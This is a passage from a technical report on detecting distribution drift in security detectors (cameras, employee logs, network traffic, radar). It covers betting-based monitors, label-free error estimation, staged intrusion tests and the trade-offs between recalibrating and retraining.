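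The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and never borrows. The gambler bets on high ranks by multiplying the capital by 1 + (*p* − 0.5) after each observation, where *p* is the observation's rank. A rank of 0.9 raises the capital by 40 percent, and a rank of 0.1 lowers it by 40 percent. If all ranks are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. If every new rank were 0.9, the capital would pass 100 after 14 observations.

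The guarantee holds because the game is fair while the inputs have not changed. A gambler who stakes 1 and quits on reaching 100 therefore cannot end with more than 1 on average. If the chance of ever reaching 100 were above 1 percent, that average would be above 1, so the chance is at most 1 percent. This is *Ville's inequality*. It covers every moment at which the capital might reach 100, so it holds however often an operator looks.

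Vovk and colleagues tested this on wine data, using a model trained on white wines and a stream that switched from white to red. Their gambler keeps part of the capital in reserve and splits the rest between bets on high ranks and bets on low ranks. The median delay was 29 red wines when the score was the distance from the nearest training example and the limit was 100. The median delay ranged from 55 to 720 when the scores were prediction errors, depending on the model and the type of error, and computing those scores requires the correct answer for every wine.

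Real monitoring adds two difficulties. Since each rank compares a new score with all earlier ones, data from after the shift gradually enter the comparison and begin to look normal. The gambler also tends to lose capital during a long quiet period and has to win it back after a shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses both, building on an earlier method that solves the first problem by comparing every score with a fixed reference set. The earlier method's median detection delay still grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 quiet observations. The new version divides the starting capital among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so one who begins just after the shift has no losses to win back. It detected shifts two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations.

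A fixed reference set only approximates the true distribution, so the method reduces the payoff of each bet in proportion to the possible error. This keeps capital from being expected to grow when the inputs haven't changed. With 1,000 reference values and 95 percent confidence, the simplest error band is √(ln(40)/2000), or about 0.043. A shift that moves the average rank from 0.50 to 0.53 is smaller than this band, so capital isn't expected to grow no matter how long the monitor runs. An opponent who keeps each change small could therefore avoid detection.

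CUSUM also has a martingale form, which signals when the capital has grown by a given factor since any earlier moment. It therefore recovers quickly after a quiet period, but its guarantee is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that even when the average wait between false signals is long, one is still certain to happen eventually.

Both guarantees require ordinary data to be exchangeable, and data collected at a fence are not, because the ranks move together every evening. Using separate monitors for day and night, or one summary value per day, removes this daily cycle but not the yearly one.

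### Two hundred cameras

At a site with 200 cameras, testing each camera daily at the 1 percent level gives two false drift signals a day, or 730 a year. If each takes half an hour to check, staff spend an hour a day on them. The larger danger is that staff learn to ignore the signals, as guards at Y-12 did with alarms.

With the Bonferroni correction, an operator would test each camera at 0.01/200, or 0.005 percent, which limits the chance of any false signal on a given day to 1 percent. The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect, and how much harder depends on the method.

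| Method | One camera at 1% | Each of 200 cameras at 0.005% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 1,000 against 200 values | Gap of 0.126 | Gap of 0.178 |
| Permutation test | 99 shuffles | 19,999 shuffles |
| Ranking against calibration windows | 99 windows | 19,999 windows |
| Betting, if every new rank is 0.9 | 14 observations | 30 observations |

Extra shuffles take only computing time, but collecting 19,999 daily calibration windows would take 55 years. The betting method scales best. Raising the limit for each camera from 100 to 20,000 keeps the chance of ever getting a false signal anywhere at the site to at most 1 percent, though detection takes about twice as long.

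The number of cameras that signal together also helps identify the cause. A signal from only one camera suggests a loose mounting or a spider's web. If 150 cameras signal on the same morning, the likely cause is snow or a software update, and one investigation can cover them all.

### Tests on logs and network traffic

Ahmed tested RankShift on three public sets of system logs: HDFS from a file-storage system, and BGL and Thunderbird from supercomputers. The labels mark faults and other anomalies, not insiders. He compared RankShift with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data and gives a high score to whatever it rebuilds badly.

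| Logs | AUC, RankShift | AUC, autoencoder | False alarms at the 5% setting | Anomalies detected at the 5% setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HDFS | 0.999 | 1.000 | 4.1% | 100% |
| BGL | 0.699 | 0.864 | 3.8% | 76% |
| Thunderbird | 0.983 | 0.949 | 4.6% | 21% |

A good AUC did not guarantee useful alerts. On Thunderbird, RankShift ranked windows very well but detected only a fifth of the anomalies at the chosen threshold. Each Thunderbird window lasts one minute, so a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent means about 66 false alerts a day.

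The false-alarm rates look close to the setting, but Ahmed divided the normal windows at random into reference, calibration and test groups. For BGL and Thunderbird, all of these windows came from the second half of the log, so the calibration data were never out of date. A drift monitor can become outdated, just like the detector it monitors. On BGL, the AUC was 0.923 with a random split but fell to 0.699 when the first half of the log served as the reference for the second.

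Ahmed also moved events between categories in BGL windows without changing the total. RankShift's AUC was 0.787 when the events moved into rare categories but 0.398, worse than chance, when they moved into common ones. An employee who switches from a rare program to a common one could therefore make the log look more normal. RankShift also does not detect a surge in which every category grows by the same factor, so Ahmed recommends monitoring volume separately.

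*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) applies a permutation test to a detector's estimates of the probability that each network traffic record is normal. The test compares histograms of these estimates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The old and new data came from 2007 and 2011 in one experiment, and from 2017 and 2019 in another.

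The published results measure how well the detector performed after it adapted, but not how often the shift test missed a change or raised a false alarm. With gaps of two and four years, the test was unlikely to miss a shift anyway. The 2019 data are also a poor model of ordinary drift because about 98 percent of the harmless records are synthetic, added because harmless records made up less than 1 percent of the original set. A test on scores would respond to such a change in base rate even if normal traffic looked the same.

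*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates. Its system groups traffic into clusters and counts the records unusually far from their cluster's centre. In one cluster on a large company's network, these outliers made up 39 of 4,265 older records and 1,926 of 10,326 newer ones, a share 20.4 times as high. Zha and colleagues chose the distance limit that made this ratio largest and reported the cluster that had changed most, so their selection may explain some of the increase. Calculating the same ratio for two months without a change would help to show how much.

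In a separate evaluation, their method reached an average recall of 84 percent and an average precision of 50 percent when only part of the traffic had changed. The 50 percent is the average of the precision for "drifted" records and the precision for "unchanged" records. Precision for unchanged records is close to 100 percent when almost everything is unchanged, so precision for drifted records must be close to zero, probably around 0.2 percent. Zha and colleagues attribute the low precision to the rarity of drifted records. The base rate therefore causes the same problem for drift monitors as for insider-threat detectors.

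### Tests on images

None of the published work described here includes a comparable test on perimeter cameras, but a test on aerial photographs is a rough substitute. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and ran them on two others. On the harder of the two, accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent for the smallest network and from 99 to 91 percent for a larger one.

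They then ran standard drift tests from two open-source tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 and 64 shifted images. Detection generally improved with window size, because smaller differences become statistically significant as the sample grows. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a large reference set, the largest gap between the two curves must be about 0.4 to be significant at the 1 percent level with 16 images, but only about 0.2 with 64. The methods also differed widely. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the curves instead of taking the largest, detected most shifts even with 16 images. The Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, needed larger windows. The ranking changed with the network and the dataset, so an operator cannot assume that the test that did best here will do best on another system.

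These detection rates were measured only on shifted windows, where a test that always raised an alarm would score 100 percent. Without a false-alarm rate for unshifted windows, an operator cannot tell which method is best. Every image in a shifted window also came from the new collection, so the change was abrupt and complete, more like moving a camera to another site than like a camera slowly losing focus.

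Methods that judge one image at a time, from a third tool called PyTorch-OOD, did much worse. Their AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77, and at a threshold that caught 95 percent of the shifted images, they flagged 83 to 88 percent of the normal ones. They take at most a few milliseconds per image, but that speed matters little for drift that develops over weeks. The time needed to collect enough images matters more. Collecting 64 images takes nearly three days at one image an hour. At one frame a second it takes about a minute, but the frames would be almost identical.

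For slow change, the longest record comes from Bristol. Li, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Year Urban Streetlight Imagery Dataset for Visual Monitoring*, released 526,096 images from 22 cameras on lamp posts, taken about once an hour from 2021 to 2025. They trained separate autoencoders for each camera, one for day and one for night. Each compresses an image into a short list of numbers *z* and then rebuilds it. Two scores measure the drift from the first three months:

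- *Centroid drift* is the distance ‖*z* − *c*₀‖ between an image's compressed form and *c*₀, the average for the first quarter.
- *Relative reconstruction error* is (*e* − *e*₀)/*e*₀, where *e* is the error in rebuilding the image and *e*₀ its average for the first quarter.

For the 11 cameras with a clear view of the lamp, centroid drift stayed low and reconstruction error fell over the years. For the 11 with an obstructed or badly aligned view, centroid drift rose steadily, especially at night, while reconstruction error fluctuated. Li and colleagues suggest that growing obstruction, changes in the surroundings or ageing sensors may have caused the rise in drift.

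A monitor that signals only when the reconstruction error rises could miss a camera that is losing focus, because a blurred picture is easier to rebuild. Li and colleagues suggest steadier lighting or less varied scenes as the reason for a falling error, but their pictures of one lamp post also become more blurred over four years. The scores were more sensitive to noise when *z* had 32 values than when it had 8 or 16, the sizes Li and colleagues recommend.

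The cameras point at the sky and record no people, and the data have few reliable fault labels. The data show that views change over several years and that two reasonable scores can give different results for the same change, but they are not enough to link a given amount of drift to a loss in detection.

### Harmless changes and invisible ones

A drift monitor can signal a change that does not worsen the detector's performance. In the Danish harbour recordings, the winning detector trained on one day of data scored as well in April as in January, while the baseline's score fell by a quarter. A monitor that compared only the images would have given the same signal for both detectors, although only the baseline had got worse.

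Monitoring the detector's scores instead of the images filters out changes that do not affect its output. Monitoring its errors would be better still, but that requires correct answers, which security operators seldom have. Vovk and colleagues note that if a model copes with a moderate covariate shift, a monitor based on its errors correctly raises no alarm, whereas one based on distance from the training data can still raise one. *MAGDiff* argues that a shift with little effect on accuracy can be a symptom of wrong assumptions or new conditions, so even an alarm about a harmless shift may justify a quick look.

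A test can also miss a change that matters, and this error is harder to correct. Suppose an employee leaves a project and loses the right to its files, but nobody updates the account. The employee keeps opening the same 20 files a day, so the logs look the same as last month's, though the access is now a violation. This is concept shift with no change in the inputs. A test that uses only the inputs still raises an alarm on just 1 percent of days, its false-alarm rate, and more data or a better distance measure would not help.

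*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a score based on the inputs alone to detect covariate shift and one that also depends on the label to detect concept shift. An insider-threat team could compute the label-dependent score for little beyond the alerts that its analysts have already investigated.

Other records can reveal some changes that the detector's inputs don't show. The personnel system holds the date an employee left a project, and the site's work orders show when a walking route for contractors opens between the fences. An operator who checks the detector's assumptions against these records can find a concept shift on the day it happens, before any image or log entry looks different.

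## Can the loss of detection be measured without labelled intrusions?

A drift monitor can show that the pictures or logs have changed, but the operator wants to know how many more intruders the detector now misses. The operator cannot estimate that from unlabelled data without assuming something about the kind of change. The available assumptions fit security monitoring rather badly, so it is more dependable to stage some intrusions and count the misses.

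### Same pictures, different intruders

Suppose a camera records 110 movements between the fences over a winter. The detector flags 10, all of them people, and classifies the other 100, all low and slow, as foxes. Those 100 might all be foxes, or five of them might be people crawling under white sheets who look exactly like foxes on camera. The pictures, scores and alarms would be identical in both cases, but the detector would have caught 10 of 10 intruders in the first and 10 of 15 in the second.

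A method that uses only unlabelled data must therefore give the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 100 percent is 33 points too high if the crawlers exist, and a compromise estimate of 83 percent is about 17 points off in either case. A longer recording does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper, points out that more unlabelled inputs describe the inputs more precisely but cannot show which set of correct answers goes with them. A sensor that distinguishes people from foxes would help, because the inputs would then differ between the two cases.

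Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use only if some assumption fixes P(*y*|*x*) in deployment. They also construct a case in which covariate shift and a change in base rate produce the same distribution of inputs.

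A simpler version shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a validation set has 500 staged intrusions and 500 harmless events, and the detector gives each event a high or low score. A high score raises an alarm. In validation, 400 of the intrusions and 50 of the harmless events score high, so 45 percent of events raise an alarm. In deployment, only 17 percent do.

| Per 1,000 events in use | Only the base rate changed | Covariate shift |
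| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms | 170 | 170 |
| Intrusions detected | 80 | 151 |
| Intrusions missed | 20 | 151 |
| Precision | 47% | 89% |
| Probability of detection | 80% | 50% |

If only the base rate changed, intrusions still score high 80 percent of the time and harmless events 10 percent, so the alarm count implies 100 intrusions per 1,000 events. Under covariate shift, a high score still means an 89 percent chance of an intrusion and a low score an 18 percent chance, as in validation. Both explanations fit the alarm count exactly. The base-rate explanation also can't be used to measure a loss of detection, because it assumes there was none.

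### Reweighting the validation data

Under covariate shift, an operator can estimate the new error rate by giving more weight to the validation examples that resemble current conditions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this approach to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Let *e*(*x*) be the detector's error rate on input *x*. It stays the same as long as neither the detector nor P(*y*|*x*) changes, so

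deployment error = Σ *p*_deploy(*x*) *e*(*x*) = Σ *p*_validation(*x*) *w*(*x*) *e*(*x*), where *w*(*x*) = *p*_deploy(*x*) / *p*_validation(*x*).

In other words, the deployment error is the average validation error with each example weighted by *w*(*x*).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 validation clips show rain, and the detector misclassifies 15 percent of the rainy clips and 2 percent of the dry ones. Its validation error is 3.3 percent. In November, 60 percent of clips show rain, so each rainy validation clip gets a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6, and each dry one gets 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. The weighted error is 9.8 percent, calculated without labelling any November clips as intrusions or non-intrusions.

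The cost is precision. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of clips drawn directly from November that would give an equally precise estimate:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

| Rainy clips among 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 265 |
| 10 | 60 | 28 |
| 0 | undefined | 1,000, misleadingly |

With only ten rainy clips, each one the detector gets wrong adds six points to the estimate. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) warn in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that a few large ratios can inflate the variance in this way. The survey describes a softer weighting for training, which raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the ten-clip estimate would be steadier but only about 3.4 percent, far below the true 9.8 percent.

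The method fails if there are no rainy clips, because calculating the weight for rain requires dividing by zero. Software that computes weights only for the clips it has would give every dry clip the same weight and report a 2 percent error, with an effective sample size that looks excellent. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) found something similar in simulated medical trials. As the trial and target populations became less similar, the effective sample size for one set of weights fell from 828 to 134. For weights from a poorly specified model, it fell only from 899 to 644, but the bias was four to seven times larger.

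Real images have thousands of dimensions instead of a rain flag, and almost every new image differs in some respect from every image in the validation set. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends selecting fewer features first, which can raise the effective sample size. An operator might weight by rain, darkness and temperature alone, but if fog also affects the detector, leaving it out breaks the assumption that *e*(*x*) is constant.

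Another problem is that harmless events dominate the total error, so a detector could miss every intruder without noticeably changing it. The operator can instead reweight the staged intrusions alone, but the weights must then describe the conditions in which real intruders will come. Unlabelled recordings are a poor guide to those conditions. They show how often it rains, for example, but intruders may prefer or avoid rain.

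### When the detector grades itself

Many detectors give a probability for each possible answer, and the largest is the detector's confidence. If the average confidence on new clips is 96 percent, the simplest estimate of the error rate is 4 percent. This works if the detector is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 96 percent confidence are right 96 percent of the time.

Garg and colleagues proposed a variant called average thresholded confidence, which relies less on the confidence scores being accurate. Suppose the detector got 5 percent of its validation clips wrong. The operator finds the confidence threshold that exactly 5 percent of those clips fall below, perhaps 0.70. If 12 percent of this month's clips fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 12 percent. On standard image and text collections, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

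Both methods depend on the detector becoming less confident when it makes more mistakes. In fog, an intruder may be almost invisible in the picture, which then looks like thousands of pictures of an empty strip. The detector classifies it as empty with high confidence, so the missed intruder raises the average confidence.

Rare threats make this worse. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and can estimate both accuracy and sensitivity (the probability of detection). Over six tasks with natural and medical images, it cut the estimation error by 43 percent in real-world classification.

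That is an improvement, but threats in employee logs are much rarer than most medical findings. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million user-days and gives each a 1 percent probability of being malicious, so about 100 of them should be malicious. If it gives each of the other 990,000 a probability of 0.01 percent, it should have missed about 99 malicious user-days, which makes its estimated probability of detection 50 percent. If it gives them 0.001 percent instead, it should have missed about 10, and the estimate rises to 91 percent. Nobody has enough labelled insider cases to tell which of the two probabilities is right.

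### Radar echoes off Yantai

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these methods on data from a coastal radar at Yantai, China. The data are 71 recordings of about a minute each, made hourly over less than three days in November 2022. The sea state, a standard measure of wave roughness, ranged from 2 to 5. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object added to the echoes.

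They trained a neural network on one recording and ran it on the other 70. They did this for eight training recordings, two for each sea state, which gave 560 cases for comparing an estimated error rate with the true one.

Their own method, probabilistic optimal transport, uses the proportions of target and wave echoes in the training data:

1. The detector gives each new echo a probability of being a target.
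2. The method matches every echo to a label, "target" or "waves", keeping the labels in the same proportions as in training.
3. It chooses the matching with the smallest total mismatch, where an echo's mismatch is 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the matched label.
4. The average mismatch is the estimated error rate.

Suppose half the training echoes were targets. In rough seas, the detector gives 20 percent of echoes a target probability of 0.98 and the rest 0.02. Its average confidence is 0.98, which suggests an error rate of 2 percent. But the method requires half the echoes to be targets, so it must match another 30 percent to "target" at a mismatch of 0.98 each, which raises the estimated error rate to about 31 percent. A thresholded version counts the mismatches above a limit instead of averaging them all. The limit is set to reproduce the known error rate on validation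 data.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true error rates. Zang and colleagues first averaged within bands of true error rate, so that the many easy recordings would not outweigh the difficult ones.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting by the detector's score | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
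| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport, thresholded | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence methods were least accurate when the detector was failing badly, and they mostly underestimated the error. An operator relying on them would have seen the most reassuring figures when the detector needed repair. A method that did well on standard image collections was off by 27 points here, so good results on other data are weak evidence that a method will work on a new sensor.

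The new methods did so much better partly because the recordings suit their assumption that class proportions stay fixed. The buoys were always in the radar's view, so the share of target echoes probably varied little, whereas the share of intrusions among events at a fence varies enormously. If half the validation set was staged intrusions, the method would estimate an error of about 50 percent on a night with no intruders, even if the detector correctly classified every event as harmless. If the validation set had a realistic proportion of one intrusion in a million events, the method would match almost every event to "harmless", and a missed intruder would barely change the estimate.

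Zang and colleagues also acknowledge that mistakes can cancel out. If the detector misses ten ships and reports ten waves as ships, the proportions look right. The method estimates the total error rate, so even an accurate estimate would not give the share of missed targets. All the recordings come from one radar at one site in one week.

### What alarm records leave out

Operators collect some labels in their daily work. NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* says a licensee must assess whether an alarm is genuine. These assessments give the precision. Calculating the probability of detection also requires the number of missed intrusions, which operators don't learn from assessing alarms.

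Suppose an insider-threat team investigates 400 alerts in a year and confirms four thefts, so precision is 1 percent. The probability of detection was 100 percent if there were no other thefts and 10 percent if another 36 went unnoticed, but the team's records are the same in both cases.

Precision can improve while detection gets worse. A team might confirm four thefts from 400 alerts one year, then lose a log source and confirm four thefts from 200 alerts the next. Precision has doubled from 1% to 2%, but the detector now misses anything that happens on the system that sent those logs.

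Some missed thefts come to light, perhaps through an audit or a police inquiry. If monitoring caught four thefts in the first year and a fifth from that year surfaces, it detected at most four in five. The true rate may be lower because other thefts may stay hidden, and quiet copying is less likely to surface than theft that causes visible damage.

Running a second detector in parallel can reveal more misses, because they show up where the two disagree. However, Zang and colleagues point out that two networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes, and comparing them would not reveal those. A buried sensor cable is a better check on a camera, because fog that obscures the camera's view does not affect the cable.

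### Twenty staged intrusions

A *seeded test* is a staged intrusion or simulated malicious act inserted into live operation. Because the testers know about every attempt, they can directly count those that raised no alarm. The walk tests done at acceptance work the same way, and repeating them through the year gives a continuing measurement instead of a single result.

Suppose a site stages 20 intrusions a month and investigates if the detector misses four or more. If *p* is the true probability of detection and the trials are independent, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

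C(20, *k*) (1 − *p*)^*k* *p*^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials are the misses. Adding up the chances for four or more gives the middle column below. The last column is for a round of 60.

| True probability of detection | Four or more misses in 20 | Eight or more misses in 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 13% | 25% |
| 80% | 59% | 93% |
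| 70% | 89% | over 99% |

Twenty trials a month have a 59 percent chance of revealing a fall in the detection rate from 95 to 80 percent in a single month, and a 93 percent chance of revealing it within three months. If the rate has not changed, the chance of at least one needless investigation in a year is about 17 percent. A fall to 90 percent is much harder to see, even though it doubles the number of missed intruders.

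Staff time is the main obstacle to testing a fence with staged crossings. An older NRC guide says that tests must be done under controlled conditions, such as direct observation of the area, to avoid compromising security. If each crossing takes a tester, an observer and an alarm-station operator 15 minutes, 20 crossings in each of 40 zones take 600 hours of work. Spreading 20 crossings over the whole site takes 15 hours but can easily miss a local failure. If one of the 40 zones stopped detecting anything, the chance of four or more undetected crossings would rise only from 1.6 percent to about 5.5 percent.

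The legally required testing frequency can be far lower. For sites with certain radioactive materials, NRC's *Maintenance and testing* rule requires tests at the manufacturer's suggested frequency, or once a year if the manufacturer suggests none. With annual tests, a detector's deterioration could go unnoticed for most of a year.

### Realism and warning

Inserting recorded intruders into the video is cheaper than sending people across the strip, and airports already do something similar on a large scale. Their X-ray systems add images of bombs, guns and knives to pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with roughly 1,200 covert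 tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Screeners who did better on the inserted images also did better in the covert tests, so the inserted images partly measured the ability to detect real items. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who spots 90 percent of inserted images to spot 90 percent of real threats. In an earlier study that they cite, screeners judged about a third of the inserted images unrealistic.

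The hit rate also rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but the data cannot show whether the screeners became more skilled or just recognised the pictures. A detector can also learn to recognise the seeded examples used to test it, if its developers add them to the training data.

The airport results measure how well people read images, but a perimeter test also has to cover the sensor. If a sharp recording of an intruder is pasted into video from a dirty camera, the dirt on the lens doesn't degrade the intruder's image, so the detector may find it easily. An operator could use inserted recordings to check the software every day and a smaller number of staged crossings to check the whole system, including the camera.

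Warning staff in advance can invalidate either kind of test. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that the Y-12 weapons plant tested its guards in June 2003 to get realistic data for its security plan. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New* quotes the inspector general's finding that two guards saw computer simulations of the four scenarios shortly before the test. He called the results "tainted and unreliable". After the 2012 break-in at the same plant, the Inspector General's *Special Report* confirmed that many of the guards had received a written security test and its answers in advance.

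Staff who know a test is coming can clean a lens or raise the detector's sensitivity the day before. Choosing random dates and sharing the schedule with only a few people outside the guard force help prevent this. Someone on duty still has to know about the test, because responding guards may be armed.

### Seeding employees' logs

A red team can easily insert a simulated theft into logs, as one did for PRODIGAL, but it has to put the records under a real employee's name. If the test works, an analyst sees evidence that this person stole files, and may then open their personnel record or call their manager about something that never happened. Suspicion may linger even after the team reveals the test, and a false entry could end up in a later investigation.

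A dummy account avoids this but makes the test less realistic, because a new account has no past habits or real colleagues to compare it with. It is better to ask volunteers to copy decoy files from their own accounts, which also tests whether the logging system records the copying. However, volunteers who know it is a test may behave differently from a thief, and a firm will probably find only a few.

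For routine measurement, the team can add the simulated acts to a separate copy of the day's logs and have the software check whether the scores would have reached the analysts' list. No analyst needs to see a name, and the false records never enter anyone's baseline. The copy still contains real employees' data, so the team has to restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. Because this method tests only the detector, the firm still needs an occasional live test to find out whether analysts recognise a theft, with someone ready to stop the inquiry before it reaches the employee's manager.

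## What happens when a drifted detector is recalibrated or retrained?

Once staged tests or a drift monitor suggest that a detector has got worse, the operator can move the alarm threshold, refresh the baseline, retrain the model, or stop using it and rely on guards and simpler sensors. The first two are forms of recalibration, because the model stays the same.

| Response | What it needs | What it leaves unproven |
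| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the threshold | Recent harmless events | The new probability of detection |
| Refresh the baseline | A recent attack-free period for each camera or employee | That the period really was attack-free, and the new probability of detection |
| Retrain | Recent labelled examples, or recent data known to be harmless | Everything that earlier tests showed about the old model |
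| Guards and simpler sensors | Enough trained staff | How many intruders they catch without the model |

### A repaired alarm screen

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless events, a mean of 3 for intruders, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. With the threshold at 2.33, the detector flags 1 percent of harmless events and detects 75 percent of intruders.

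Then the bushes beside the fence grow, and harmless scores shift to N(1,1). The false-positive rate rises to about 9 percent, so a site with 1,000 harmless events a day gets 92 false alarms instead of 10. The operator moves the threshold to 3.33, which restores the 1 percent rate. The alarm screen looks normal again, but the detector now catches only about 37 percent of intruders, half the share it caught before the shift.

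The operator can't see the loss, because harmless events contain no information about how intruders score. A shift in harmless scores could come with a change in intruders' scores. A new camera setting might raise both, while fog might make intruders harder to see.

| Average intruder score after the shift | Detection at 2.33 | Detection at 3.33 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises to 4 | 95% | 75% |
| Stays at 3 | 75% | 37% |
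| Falls to 2 | 37% | 9% |

The false alarms are identical in all three cases. Staging twenty intrusions would usually show which case applies, since a detector with the new threshold would catch about 15, 7 or 2 of them, depending on the case.

If intruder scores stay at 3, no threshold restores both original figures, because the gap between the two averages has shrunk from three standard deviations to two. The operator can keep 75 percent detection by accepting 9 percent false positives, or accept lower detection to get fewer false positives, such as 55 percent detection with 3 percent false positives.

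Even the false-positive rate is uncertain after recalibration. If the threshold is set to flag 1 percent of 1,000 recent harmless events, only ten events lie above it, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 percent.

### Refreshing the baseline

In this example, subtracting the new average for harmless activity from every score has exactly the same effect as moving the threshold. But refreshing the baseline has an advantage when only some cameras or employees have changed.

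Suppose a merger raises the normal scores of half the staff by 1, and a theft adds 3 to anyone's normal score. A single threshold for everyone would have to rise to 3.08 to keep false positives at 1 percent. The detector would then catch 82 percent of thefts by the affected half and 47 percent of thefts by the other half. With a separate baseline for each half, it would catch 75 percent in both.

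Recalibrating or retraining a drifted detector depends on the refresh period being free of attacks. If an employee copies 60 extra files a day throughout that period, the new baseline includes the theft. An operator with a year of camera recordings can avoid part of the problem by saving last winter's baseline and reusing it when the snow returns.

### Four years at a water-treatment testbed

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) compares recalibration with retraining on recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant used as a testbed for security research. The recordings run from 2015 to 2019 and include staged attacks, so detection can be measured as well as false alarms. This is industrial monitoring, so the results may not carry over to fences or employee logs.

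Their neural network learns how 51 sensors and actuators normally vary together. For every ten-second interval, it estimates what each should read, and the average error is the anomaly score. The system raises an alarm when the score jumps by more than a threshold from one interval to the next. Koistinen and colleagues set the threshold so that about one harmless interval in 1,000 would exceed it, or roughly one false alarm every three hours. Trained on normal operation in 2015, the model detected 20 of that year's 41 attacks.

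On attack-free data from 2017, the same model's false-positive rate rose to about 1 percent, or three to four alarms an hour. The alarms came repeatedly from the same few sensors, which suggests their readings had drifted.

Koistinen and colleagues then reset the 2015 model's threshold using the 2017 data and, separately, trained a new model on the same data. As in the threshold example, both repairs kept false positives near the target on recordings from 2019, but neither model detected the 2019 attacks well.

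They take the failure of recalibration as indirect evidence of concept shift, which they say always requires retraining. That may be right, but their retrained model also failed, so the experiment does not show that retraining solves the problem. The plant may have changed again between 2017 and 2019, in which case a new model would have needed data from 2019.

The later tests were also short, with only five or six attacks on the physical sensors in each four-hour recording. In a version that used network traffic, the updated models detected two attacks in December 2019. The total was six according to the paper's text, but ten according to its table of datasets. The original model had detected 22 of 41 attacks in network traffic. A detector with the same detection rate would catch two or fewer of six attacks about 28 percent of the time, but two or fewer of ten only about 3 percent of the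 time. The result is weak evidence of a decline if there were six attacks and fairly strong evidence if there were ten.

Recalibration also needs a lot of data when false alarms have to be rare. With about six days of normal operation, Koistinen and colleagues could not reliably set the false alarm rate below 0.1 percent. They cite a warning that even one false alarm every six months can be too many for an industrial plant. Setting a threshold that strict from past scores alone would take well over six months of attack-free recordings.

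### Incremental and full retraining

A 2025 experiment compared two ways of retraining a random forest that classifies network traffic. The researchers used UWF-ZeekDataFall22, about 700,000 connection records from the University of West Florida's cyber range, and tested the model on ten batches of new data. Without retraining, its accuracy fell from 92.5 percent on the first batch to 73.7 percent on the last. With incremental retraining, in which the researchers added each batch to the training data before testing on the next, accuracy rose from 91.6 to 95.5 percent. Full retraining on the original data and the first seven batches gave more than 99 percent accuracy but took about 22 minutes, compared with three for incremental retraining.

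The 99 percent is not directly comparable with the 95.5 percent because the researchers tested the fully retrained model on a random fifth of the same pool of data, while the incrementally retrained model had to classify the next batch. They also created the drift artificially by mixing records that the model had already seen with a changing share of new ones and inserting attacks. Part of the original decline may therefore only show that the model did worse on unfamiliar records. The experiment supports the claim that retraining can help, but it's poor evidence about how much full retraining adds.

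*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines when a retrained model should replace the one in service. It uses three public network traffic datasets and measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of harmless traffic correctly passed. The old model was trained on 2,000 examples each of harmless and malicious traffic. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy when an operator always installs the new model rather than never updating.

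| Conditions | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drift, 512 new examples of each kind | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
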